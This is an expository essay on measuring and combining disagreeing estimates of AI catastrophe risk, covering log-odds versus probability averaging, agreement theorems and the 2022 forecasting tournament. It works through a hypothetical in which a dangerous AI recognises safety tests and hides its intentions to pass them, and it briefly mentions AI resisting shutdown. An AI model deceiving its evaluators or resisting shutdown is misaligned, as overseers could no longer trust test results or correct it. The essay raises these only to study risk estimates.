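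Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are helpful even if the risk is negligible. This is a very demanding version of the second rule, because a program whose only benefit was to reduce existential risk would fail it, however little the program cost. A reader replied that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also be helpful if it turns out to be high.

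Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else could just as reasonably put the burden on the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They can judge this without knowing whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, but they do need to compare the risk with restrictions to the risk without them. That comparison may be easier to get right than an estimate of either risk. The graduates similarly kept two risks in the same order even though their estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million.

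## How two people who disagree should combine their estimates

Suppose Ada and Ben trust their numbers enough to want a joint estimate, perhaps because their committee has to report a single figure. If they take the midpoint, the result again depends on the scale. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the midpoint in log-odds is 1.7%, about a sixth as high.

### Two midpoints

To average the probabilities, Ada and Ben add them and divide by two. To average the log-odds, they multiply their odds and take the square root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

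$$\frac{0.0012+0.2}{2}\approx 0.10\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{1}{832}\times\frac{1}{4}}\approx\frac{1}{58}$$

Odds of 1 to 58 are a probability of 1.7%. If they settle on 10%, each moves by ten percentage points, but Ada's odds rise 93-fold while Ben's fall by a little more than half. If they settle on 1.7%, each changes their odds by a factor of 14, but Ben comes down by 18 percentage points while Ada goes up by less than two.

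The main theoretical argument for averaging log-odds is that the result doesn't depend on whether people combine their estimates before or after they update on new evidence. It seems wrong for a committee's answer to depend on that order. As before, evidence that both accept as 100 to 1 for danger takes Ada to 10.7% and Ben to 96.2%. If they average log-odds, they end up at 63% in either order. If they average probabilities, they end up at 53% when they update first and 92% when they combine first.

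A good reply is that the weights should change with the evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks that either Ada or Ben is right, and that each is equally likely to be. The evidence for danger is about 19 times as probable on Ben's view as on Ada's, because he expected danger more, so the outsider should now give his view 19 times the weight. The weighted average of 10.7% and 96.2% is then 92%, exactly the answer from combining first. If this reply is right, the committee's mistake was to keep giving both members equal weight after one of them had predicted the evidence much better.

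*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the outsider's method. If one expert is right and you can't tell which, the average probability is the correct answer. The essay also notes that averaging log-odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters are asked which of three companies will win a race, and one of the three is certain to win. Each forecaster gives a different company 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log-odds gives every company 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. One could scale the answers up to a third each, but then a company's chance would rise just because someone had asked about its competitors.

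Because average log-odds are sensitive to tiny answers, one such answer can also change a committee's decision. If Ada said one in a billion instead of 0.12%, her average with Ben would still be 10%, but their midpoint in log-odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.0016%. With the thresholds used earlier, a committee that averaged probabilities would support the $20 trillion precaution, while one that averaged log-odds would reject even the $100 billion program. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives this sensitivity as an argument against averaging log-odds.

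A reader of the essay replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1%, which would make the tickets a very good investment. But another reader described a case with similar numbers in which the tenth person is right, so the numbers alone can't show whether the outlier is mistaken. In that case, ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine of them work out how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19.

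Averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.116 compared with 0.122 (lower is better). Averaging log-odds usually gives a more extreme answer, so part of its advantage may come from correcting for forecasters' underconfidence. The forecasts ran only from 1% to 99%, so we can't tell from them which rule is better when someone's estimate is 0.12%.

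Each of the two rules for combining estimates matches one of the two scoring rules. Suppose Ada and Ben's committee would otherwise toss a coin and report one of their estimates. On the Brier score, reporting 10% gives the largest guaranteed improvement over the coin toss, 0.0099 whether or not the catastrophe happens. On the logarithmic score, reporting 1.7% gives the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.095. So any reason someone already has to prefer one of these scores is also a reason to prefer the corresponding midpoint.

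### How one survey gave both 18.7% and 1.6%

The choice of midpoint made a large difference in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The essay adapted Joe Carlsmith's model, which divides the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps that must all happen. For example, developers must find aligned systems much harder to build than misaligned ones, and a misaligned system must gain enough power to disempower humanity. The essay used a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who estimated the probability of each step given the steps before it. The averages ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%.

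The author then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each one, a computer picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers. Low answers had a large effect. If four steps have a probability of 60% and the fifth has 10%, the product is about 1% even if the last step has 100%. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. The geometric mean of the odds across all the worlds was 1.6%, which the author presented as the community's best estimate.

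Readers objected that this was the wrong mean. If there is a 5% chance of being in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, already more than 1.6%. Or suppose a coin toss decides whether you draw from a box with 1 red ball in 100 or one with 49 in 100. Your chance of drawing red is 25%, but the midpoint in log-odds is only 9%. Someone who relied on the 9% would turn down a bet that pays $80 for red and costs $20 otherwise, although the bet is worth $5 on average.

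This objection seems decisive against using 1.6% as a probability. Random sampling doesn't lower the average risk. The computer drew the six answers independently, so the average of the products should equal the product of the averages, apart from random variation. The low estimate therefore comes from averaging log-odds across worlds. The essay puts the simple average at "perhaps around 15%", while a reader calculated 9.65%, possibly because the table of averages was based on log-odds. Even the lower figure is about six times 1.6%.

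The author's reply, that the distribution matters more than either mean, is a better argument. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which before choosing a strategy may be very valuable. But the simulated worlds may not reliably show how likely each possibility is. Most of them combine answers from several people, so a world might have one person's optimism about alignment and another's pessimism about containment. The author acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the answers are correlated. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, mixing their answers understates the average risk.

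### Equal weight for a peer

Philosophers usually ask what you should believe when someone as capable as you disagrees. David Christensen gives the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out that everyone owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks you should now be about equally confident in the two answers. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends the equal weight view, the general principle that you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own.

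Equal weight sounds like a rule for taking averages, but Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show that ordinary averaging can produce a conclusion both people reject. Their example uses abstract propositions, but suppose the question is how a treaty on AI relates to the chance of a catastrophe. Two people give these probabilities:

| | First person | Second person | Average |
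|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty and catastrophe | 10% | 55% | 32.5% |
| Treaty, no catastrophe | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| No treaty, catastrophe | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| No treaty, no catastrophe | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Catastrophe overall | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Catastrophe if there is a treaty | 33% | 69% | 59% |

Both people think a catastrophe is less likely if there is a treaty, but the average of their probabilities implies that it is more likely if there is one. This happens because the second person assigns higher probabilities to both a treaty and a catastrophe, so averaging creates a positive correlation between the two that neither person believed in.

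Averaging logarithms avoids this problem. If the two people take the geometric mean of each of the first four rows and scale the results to add up to 100%, the chance of catastrophe is 55.0% overall and 51.2% with a treaty. In a table like this one, the method never reverses a link that both people see. Its drawback is that the answer depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. Dividing them only into catastrophe and no catastrophe, and taking the midpoint of 40% and 70% in log-odds, gives 55.5% overall.

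Jehle and Fitelson also consider rules that only come close to the average. These can respect Bayes' rule, but the two people may have to choose between reaching exactly the same estimate and moving equally far. Jehle and Fitelson don't say which is truer to the idea of equal weight. McCutcheon criticizes their argument against splitting the difference and notes that Bayesian updating comes close to doing so in special cases.

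Another problem with averaging is that the result can depend on the order in which someone meets peers. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes someone at 30% who meets peers at 50% and 80%. Averaging with each in turn gives 60% if the peer at 80% comes last and 52.5% if that peer comes first. Averaging with both at once gives 53.3%.

### When agreement should make both people more confident

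The right combined estimate is sometimes higher than both individual estimates, which an average can never be. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage and asks a colleague to work it out independently. The colleague reaches the same dosage with 96% confidence. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though an independent check has just confirmed the result.

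Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead. They call the rule Upco, for "updating on the credences of others":

$$\text{new odds}=\text{odds}_A\times\text{odds}_B$$

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem under a simple assumption about the other person's reliability. Suppose Ada thinks the chance that Ben reports a probability $q$ is proportional to $q$ if the claim is true and to $1-q$ if it is false. Then his report has a likelihood ratio of $q/(1-q)$, which equals his odds, so she should multiply her odds by his. The doctors end up at 99.9%. Two people at 80% each have odds of 4 to 1, so together they reach 16 to 1, or 94%.

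For Ada and Ben, the result is startling. Their combined odds are 1 to about 3,300, or 0.03%, so Ada becomes less worried after talking to someone who puts the risk at 20%. The rule effectively treats 50% as the neutral starting point, which makes Ben's 20% evidence of 4 to 1 against a catastrophe. If they both started somewhere else, they should divide by their shared starting odds so as not to count them twice:

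$$\text{new odds}=\frac{\text{odds}_A\times\text{odds}_B}{\text{odds}_{\text{start}}}$$

Suppose both started at 1%. Ada must then have seen evidence of about 8 to 1 against danger, and Ben evidence of about 25 to 1 for it. Their combined evidence is about 3 to 1 for danger, which raises their shared estimate to 2.9%.

| Rule | 0.12% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10% | 80% |
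| Average the log-odds | 1.7% | 80% |
| Multiply the odds | 0.03% | 94% |
| Multiply the odds, both having started at 1% | 2.9% | 99.9% |

*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses an earlier result that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying your odds by another person's effectively adds their evidence to yours. This is appropriate if their evidence is new to you. But if two people both know that a die is fair, each gives odds of 1 to 5 for rolling a six. Multiplying gives 1 to 25, which is absurd because it counts the same fact twice. Easwaran and colleagues present this multiplication rule, called Upco, as a shortcut for people with independent evidence and suggest changes for other cases.

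People who argue about AI have mostly read the same papers and followed the same news, so multiplying their odds would count a lot of evidence twice. If Ada and Ben have different evidence, they should try to identify it and add it up. If they have the same evidence but interpret it differently, a committee that can't tell whose interpretation is better has good reason to average their probabilities. The midpoint in log-odds, 1.7%, is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which case applies, but a funder shouldn't mistake it for the chance that either Ada or Ben is right.

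### What happens if they keep talking

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people's estimates must be equal, even if neither has any idea what the other's evidence is. The two people must have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. They must be honest and follow Bayes' rule. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

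The theorem doesn't describe how people reach agreement. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied the obvious method, in which two people take turns announcing their current estimates. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from nine balls numbered 1 to 9, and Ada and Ben want to estimate the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Ada learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. The ball is a 1.

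1. Ada knows the number is in 1–3, so she says 33%. Ben knows it is in 1–4, so he says 50%.
2. Ben's 50% tells Ada that the number is in 1–4. She already knew that, and says 33% again.
3. Ben now reasons that if the ball were a 4, Ada would have known it by this point and said 100%. The number must therefore be in 1–3, and he changes his estimate to 33%.

Ada and Ben have agreed without describing their evidence. Ben moved all the way to Ada's estimate, not to a midpoint, after hearing her repeat it. The process always ends in agreement if the number of possible situations is finite.

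Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, points out that this is very unlike a normal argument. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. Before hearing Bob's response, Alice should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, so she can't expect it to stay below hers. Likewise, if Ada and Ben met Aumann's conditions, Ben could announce his 20% and expect Ada's next estimate to average 20%. If he is fairly sure that she will still be under 1%, at least one of the conditions has failed.

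Two people can agree and still be inaccurate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives the example of two people who each see the result of their own coin toss and estimate the probability that the results differ. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other, although their two results together would give the answer. The paper proves that people who agree are also close to the best estimate from their pooled information if their evidence is substitutable, which roughly means that each person's evidence is less useful to someone who already has the other's.

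Two people's evidence about AI sometimes needs to be considered together. Suppose Ada knows whether a system can deceive its testers, and Ben knows whether its developers rely on those tests. If there is danger only when both are true, each fact is more useful to someone who knows the other. Ada and Ben could agree on an estimate without learning each other's facts, so they would do better to explain their reasons than to trade estimates.

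### How close counts as agreement

Even honest people might need an impossibly long conversation to agree. Aaronson expected to find that this was the real obstacle, but proved that it isn't. For two people's estimates to be within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough for them to exchange a number of short messages on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

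This number doesn't depend on how much they know. The messages don't have to contain exact estimates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) analyzes a version in which each person says only whether their estimate is higher than, lower than or about the same as the one an outsider would reach from the conversation so far.

But $\varepsilon$ is a distance in absolute probability. If it is one percentage point, someone at 0.1% and someone at 0.9% count as agreeing before they speak, although their odds differ by a factor of about nine. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of a point would tell them apart, but it would also make the bound 100 times as large. With $\delta$ at 5%, the bound would rise from about 200,000 messages to about 20 million, ignoring constant factors.

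The other part of the guarantee is also weak for rare dangers, because it allows agreement to fail in a fraction $\delta$ of cases, as judged by the common prior. If alarming evidence would turn up in only 1% of cases, two people could fail to agree in all of those cases, where agreement matters most, and still satisfy the theorem with $\delta$ at 5%.

Frongillo and colleagues recognize the problem with absolute distances, noting that two people who put the probability of a catastrophe at $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-2}$ agree closely by squared distance but arguably disagree strongly. They extend Aaronson's result to a family of other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much worse one person expects the other to do on the logarithmic score. The amount of communication needed to reach agreement still doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

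KL divergence only partly reflects the gap in log-odds. The person at $10^{-2}$ expects the other to score worse by about 0.17, which is the KL divergence and is much larger than the squared distance of 0.0001. But if both people divide their estimates by 10,000, the divergence falls to about 0.00002, while the gap in log-odds stays at 18.4. A large ratio between two small probabilities increases KL divergence, but by less as the probabilities get smaller. That may be a sensible compromise, because tiny differences in probability rarely affect decisions.

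*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves limits on how far apart people's estimates can be when they have only approximate common knowledge of them, as when they communicate over a noisy channel. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who tell each other which action they expect to be best, instead of stating probabilities. Even in games that are simple by the paper's measure, they may need to exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree. So Aaronson's bound for probabilities doesn't automatically apply to people who want to agree about what to do.

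### Why debates about AI don't end this way

Since the length of the conversation isn't the main obstacle to agreement, Aaronson concludes that the important question is why people have different priors. Suppose Ada and Ben trace their disagreement to different teachers. They may have had the same prior before they met those teachers, and what they learned afterward is just evidence. If they keep going back, they may end up tracing the disagreement to their genes. Ben would then have to ask why he should trust a view that he would have rejected if he had been born with Ada's genes.

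This is a good reason for both to be humble, but it doesn't give them a common prior to use in an argument. Neither can list every experience that shaped their expectations about new technology, governments or intelligence, let alone agree with the other on how much each one should count. Ada may have spent years watching predictions of disaster fail, while Ben spent them watching AI do things that experts had called impossible.

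The other conditions fail too. Ben can learn from Ada's number only if he knows what she would have said had she seen different evidence. In the example with the balls, he knew which groups of numbers she could tell apart. But if Ada says 0.12%, he may not know whether she has studied alignment closely or has never taken the subject seriously. People also have reasons to give public estimates that differ somewhat from what they believe, and two people who quote a p(doom) may mean different outcomes or dates. Their estimates are then not common knowledge, even if both have read the numbers.

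In the earlier example of a deceptive AI system, the same evidence made both Ada and Ben more worried, but by different amounts. Different background beliefs can also make it rational for them to move in opposite directions. Suppose a company tests its newest AI system for signs of deception and finds none. To keep the sums simple, suppose there will be a catastrophe if the system is dangerous and not otherwise. Ada and Ben agree on three things:

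- A safe system would pass 60% of the time, because even a safe system sometimes makes suspicious mistakes.
- A dangerous system that can't tell it is being tested would pass 10% of the time.
- A dangerous system that can tell would hide its intentions and pass 99% of the time.

They disagree only about whether a dangerous system could tell. Ada puts the chance at 10% and Ben at 90%. Their likelihood ratios for a clean result are therefore

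$$\frac{0.1\times0.99+0.9\times0.1}{0.6}\approx0.3\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.9\times0.99+0.1\times0.1}{0.6}\approx1.5$$

Ada finds the result reassuring and lowers her estimate from 0.12% to 0.04%. Ben is a little suspicious of such a good result and raises his from 20% to 27%. The ratio of their odds grows from 208 to about 990, and the gap in percentage points also grows. Neither has ignored the evidence or misapplied Bayes' rule. Estimates can move apart in a similar way when each side trusts its own experts to interpret a test.

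More clean results would push them further apart if their views about the tests stayed the same. But evidence could change those views. For example, researchers could train a system to deceive and check whether it behaves differently when it can recognize a test. If Ada and Ben both came to think a dangerous system had a 50% chance of recognizing a test, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for each of them. Both would become slightly less worried, and the ratio of their odds would stay the same.

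## What the 2022 tournament found

In the XPT, a tournament held online from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people with very different estimates of existential risk to argue with one another. In a retrospective, Morris recalls that the organizers expected participants to learn from each other's arguments and end up with similar probabilities. On AI, the gap between the experts' median and the superforecasters' median shrank by about half in percentage points, but by less than a fifth in log-odds.

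### The participants and the four stages

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but someone must have swapped the two figures, because the same write-up includes estimates of AI risk from 88 superforecasters.

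Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, described the recruiting to 80,000 Hours. The organizers wrote to people at universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change, and asked their own contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them were experts. Karger calls the group a convenience sample and doesn't claim it represents experts in general.

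A reader of Hadshar's post pointed out that 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the experts' estimates. But Karger gives two reasons the sample might understate the gap between the groups. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join, and three superforecasters declined because they didn't think the risks were real enough to be worth forecasting.

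Everyone estimated the chance of a catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as spending on AI. They worked in four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
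2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams of superforecasters, and experts in teams that mixed the different fields. Everyone could then revise.
3. The organizers merged these into teams containing both groups, who argued and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

People had to explain their forecasts as well as give numbers, and they wrote more than five million words.

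### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Karger and two colleagues had warned in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. For the shorter-range questions, the organizers set money aside and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule. They also gave cash prizes for persuasion to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

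A small bonus paid in 2100 wouldn't motivate forecasters today, so for questions that far ahead the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and could earn money for predicting well. If the people you have to predict are well informed and trying to be accurate, your best guess about their answer should depend heavily on your best guess about the truth. This wouldn't work with random passersby, because you might expect them to answer 50% to any difficult question.

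Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, who answered short-range questions. A third got no reward for accuracy, a third earned more for accurate forecasts, and a third earned more for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unrewarded group.

However, the method can't reward people for their own beliefs when they know that others disagree. Suppose Ben thinks the risk is 20% but expects superforecasters to say 0.5%. He earns the most by answering 0.5%, and earns nothing extra for thinking carefully about his 20%. The organizers therefore asked for people's own estimates separately, without paying for accuracy. The well-known medians come from those estimates.

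The people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates themselves. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. If skill at predicting other people's forecasts carries over to predicting the distant future, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps just because they had spent a lot of time talking to each other.

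### The gap on AI and on other risks

The table compares the final gaps on AI with the gaps on other risks, calculated from the medians that Karger and Hadshar report.

| Risk by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Probability gap | Ratio of odds | Natural log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 points | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 points | 8.1 | 2.1 |
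| Nuclear extinction | 0.5% | 0.074% | 0.4 points | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | About 0 | About 1 | About 0 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 points | 6.3 | 1.8 |

The experts in each row are specialists in that risk, where the tournament had any. The gap between experts and superforecasters is about six times as large for AI extinction as for nuclear extinction in percentage points, but almost the same size in log-odds. If disagreement is measured by evidence, all the attention to the AI gap is slightly puzzling, since nuclear specialists and superforecasters were nearly as far apart on a danger that people have studied since 1945.

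The size of the disagreement also depends on the date. For AI extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%. For 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%. From 2030 to 2050 to 2100, the gap grows from 0.02 to 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, while the ratio of the odds falls from about 200 to 37 to 8. A large part of the disagreement in log-odds is therefore about how soon AI could kill everyone.

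Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to lead to extinction. The results are surprisingly close, at 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' 4% for catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction imply a chance of only about 2%. Several teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, since two million people live in the Sahara and some isolated tribes have no contact with the rest of the world. But that argument can't explain much of the gap between the groups on AI extinction, because most of the gap already exists for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

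The pathogen estimates come from a survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing pathogens would spread dangerous information. The superforecasters' median estimates for engineered pathogens were 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. For natural pathogens, they were 1% and 0.0018%. One biology expert, whose estimates were higher than the superforecasters', said they weren't persuaded because of the restrictions on what people could discuss.

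Although the two groups gave very different probabilities, they had similar priorities. The organizers asked how people would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, before and after the tournament. When the organizers asked about $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters put AI slightly behind nuclear war in the final survey. So they seem to have given AI the largest share of the extra resources because they thought it was neglected, not because they thought it was the greatest danger. Dividing a fixed budget doesn't show how large each group thought the budget should be, which is where a difference in probability would matter most.

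### How much the gap closed

Karger gave 80,000 Hours the medians for AI extinction by 2100 from the first stage, when people made their forecasts alone. They can be compared with the final ones:

| | Stage one | Final | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | |
| Probability gap | 5.5 points | 2.6 points | 52% |
| Ratio of odds | 12.7 | 8.1 | |
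| Natural log-odds gap | 2.54 | 2.09 | 18% |

The 18% is approximate, because rounding in the two starting medians could put it anywhere from 11% to 23%. The same rounding makes little difference in percentage points.

Both groups became less worried. The experts cut their odds by a factor of about 2.1, which moved them toward the superforecasters, but the superforecasters also cut theirs, by a factor of about 1.3, which moved them away from the experts. The superforecasters' change was only 0.12 percentage points, but in log-odds it offset 38% of the narrowing from the experts' change.

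If both groups had read the same reassuring evidence and divided their odds by 1.3, the experts would have gone from 6% to about 4.6%. The gap would have shrunk by almost 1.3 percentage points, 44% of the actual narrowing, without either group persuading the other. Karger suggests that news during those months, such as the growing attention to AI safety, may have lowered the experts' estimates.

The convergence looks less impressive when measured by the precaution thresholds used earlier. With a loss of $80 quadrillion and a precaution that removes 1% of the risk, the groups initially disagreed about precautions that cost between $4 trillion and $48 trillion. By the end, they disagreed about those that cost between $3 trillion and $24 trillion. They had stopped disagreeing about measures that cost between $24 trillion and $48 trillion, which nobody is likely to propose, but had started disagreeing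 about those that cost between $3 trillion and $4 trillion.

It is also unclear how many people changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few did, even among the most active participants. That is compatible with the experts' median falling by half, because the median of 29 AI experts is the fifteenth-highest answer, and a few people near the middle can move it a long way. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. If the two medians came from different sets of people, the experts' median could have fallen partly because worried experts left. Karger thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their estimates much, but can't be sure.

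The difference between the first and last gaps was statistically significant at the 5% level. Karger doesn't put much weight on this, because the test treats the forecasts as independent, but the participants had spent months reading one another's. Forecasts also converged somewhat on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from any cause.

The organizers' descriptions of these results make more sense in log-odds than in percentage points. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", and Morris writes that participants disagreed about AI extinction nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. About 82% of the gap remained in log-odds, but only 48% in percentage points. In the interview, Karger gave both measures and said anyone who cares only about ratios should conclude there wasn't much convergence.

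For the arrival date of advanced AI, the organizers measured convergence by the change in the standard deviation of each group's estimates. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the standard deviation fell by 38% among the superforecasters and rose by 35% among the experts. This shows whether the members of each group came to agree with each other, but both groups could become unanimous without moving any closer together.

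### Why so few people changed their minds

Many participants blamed the quality of the discussion. One said that only about a third of their group had taken part in it. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Laird, another participant, had often learned something and changed a belief in conversation but couldn't remember doing so in a comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls instead. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account a reader quoted under Hadshar's post, thought the first round of discussion was moderately productive but that people were running out of things to say after a couple of weeks. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months and covered 59 questions, but he would have preferred to concentrate on a few that mattered, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman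 ability.

Karger read many of the exchanges and agrees that they varied a lot. In some, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. They could go on like this without making progress. In better exchanges, one person would point out a fact the other had forgotten, and the other would change a forecast.

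Thin discussion must have reduced convergence in the tournament, but it can't be the whole explanation if even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. This is an imperfect test, because an active participant may have had nobody good to argue with. The organizers ran the 2023 project with skeptics and concerned participants partly to see whether closer engagement on AI alone would produce more convergence.

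McCluskey also thought the tournament lacked people who could make the case for AI risk well. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was more of the hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely at that progress. McCluskey's one clear success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the problem began to look solvable to them. But the person probably had other doubts that the two never got around to discussing.

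Superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by about three to one, so a shortage of good advocates is plausible. That would explain why the superforecasters' median didn't rise, but it explains less well why the experts' median fell by half, unless the experts were yielding to the majority or hadn't held their views very firmly. Another participant had the opposite complaint, though both could be true. This participant said that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their arguments.

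The writer Scott Alexander offered a related explanation. Many participants were new to the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and a couple of months spent on them among dozens of other questions may not be enough even for a clever person. The teams' written summaries do mention AI systems that improve themselves, resist being shut down, or use up resources people need to live, but participants could have read these arguments without absorbing them. If unfamiliarity was the main obstacle, though, some superforecasters should have changed their minds as AI became harder to ignore. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the organizers went back to a few participants and, according to Alexander, most of them stuck to their estimates. This is a weak test because it covered only a few people and a few months.

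The two sides may also have started from different base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened in the past. The groups agreed almost exactly about asteroids and other natural dangers, which have a long record to count from. This agreement also shows that the experts weren't just gloomier about everything. For AI, some teams argued from the poor record of past predictions about AI and from the fact that nothing has ever killed nearly all of humanity. Others argued from the speed of recent progress, which had surprised most forecasters.

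The forecasts of economic growth fit this explanation well. The experts expected advanced AI around 2046 and the superforecasters around 2060, which is not a large difference for forecasts that far ahead. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters therefore expected advanced AI but little change in how the economy behaved.

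A survey after the tournament helps to separate forecasts of AI's arrival from forecasts of its effects. Among the people who answered it, the median forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 had been 2% for experts and 0.225% for superforecasters. When the organizers told them to assume that AI able to replace human labor had arrived by 2070, their medians for extinction by 2100 rose to 6% and 1%. The gap nearly tripled in percentage points, from 1.8 to 5, but shrank by 16% in log-odds. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 7% and 3%, a gap 60% smaller in log-odds than the original. The comparison isn't exact, because the later questions weren't limited to extinction caused by AI, but it suggests that the groups disagreed less about whether such AI is dangerous than about how quickly the danger would follow.

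But different base rates don't explain everything. Nuclear war has a much longer record than AI, with decades of crises and near misses to study, yet the gap in log-odds was almost as large. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear war and biological risks. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. It could also fit a view about AI alone, if people expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

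Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favor a more psychological explanation. They write that the lack of movement in the forecasts is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views than if they weigh faint clues about the distant future as Bayes' rule requires. On this explanation, people look for confirmation more freely when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long term and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

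One would expect that pattern from wishful or fearful thinking, but also from someone who sincerely believes that AI progress is exponential. As Karger pointed out in the interview, an exponential curve looks almost flat near its start, so a person who expects a sudden acceleration in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024. People who follow Bayes' rule can also move apart, as Ada and Ben did over the clean safety test. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain in this way, so it is better evidence that something other than careful updating was going on.

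## What the 2023 adversarial collaboration found

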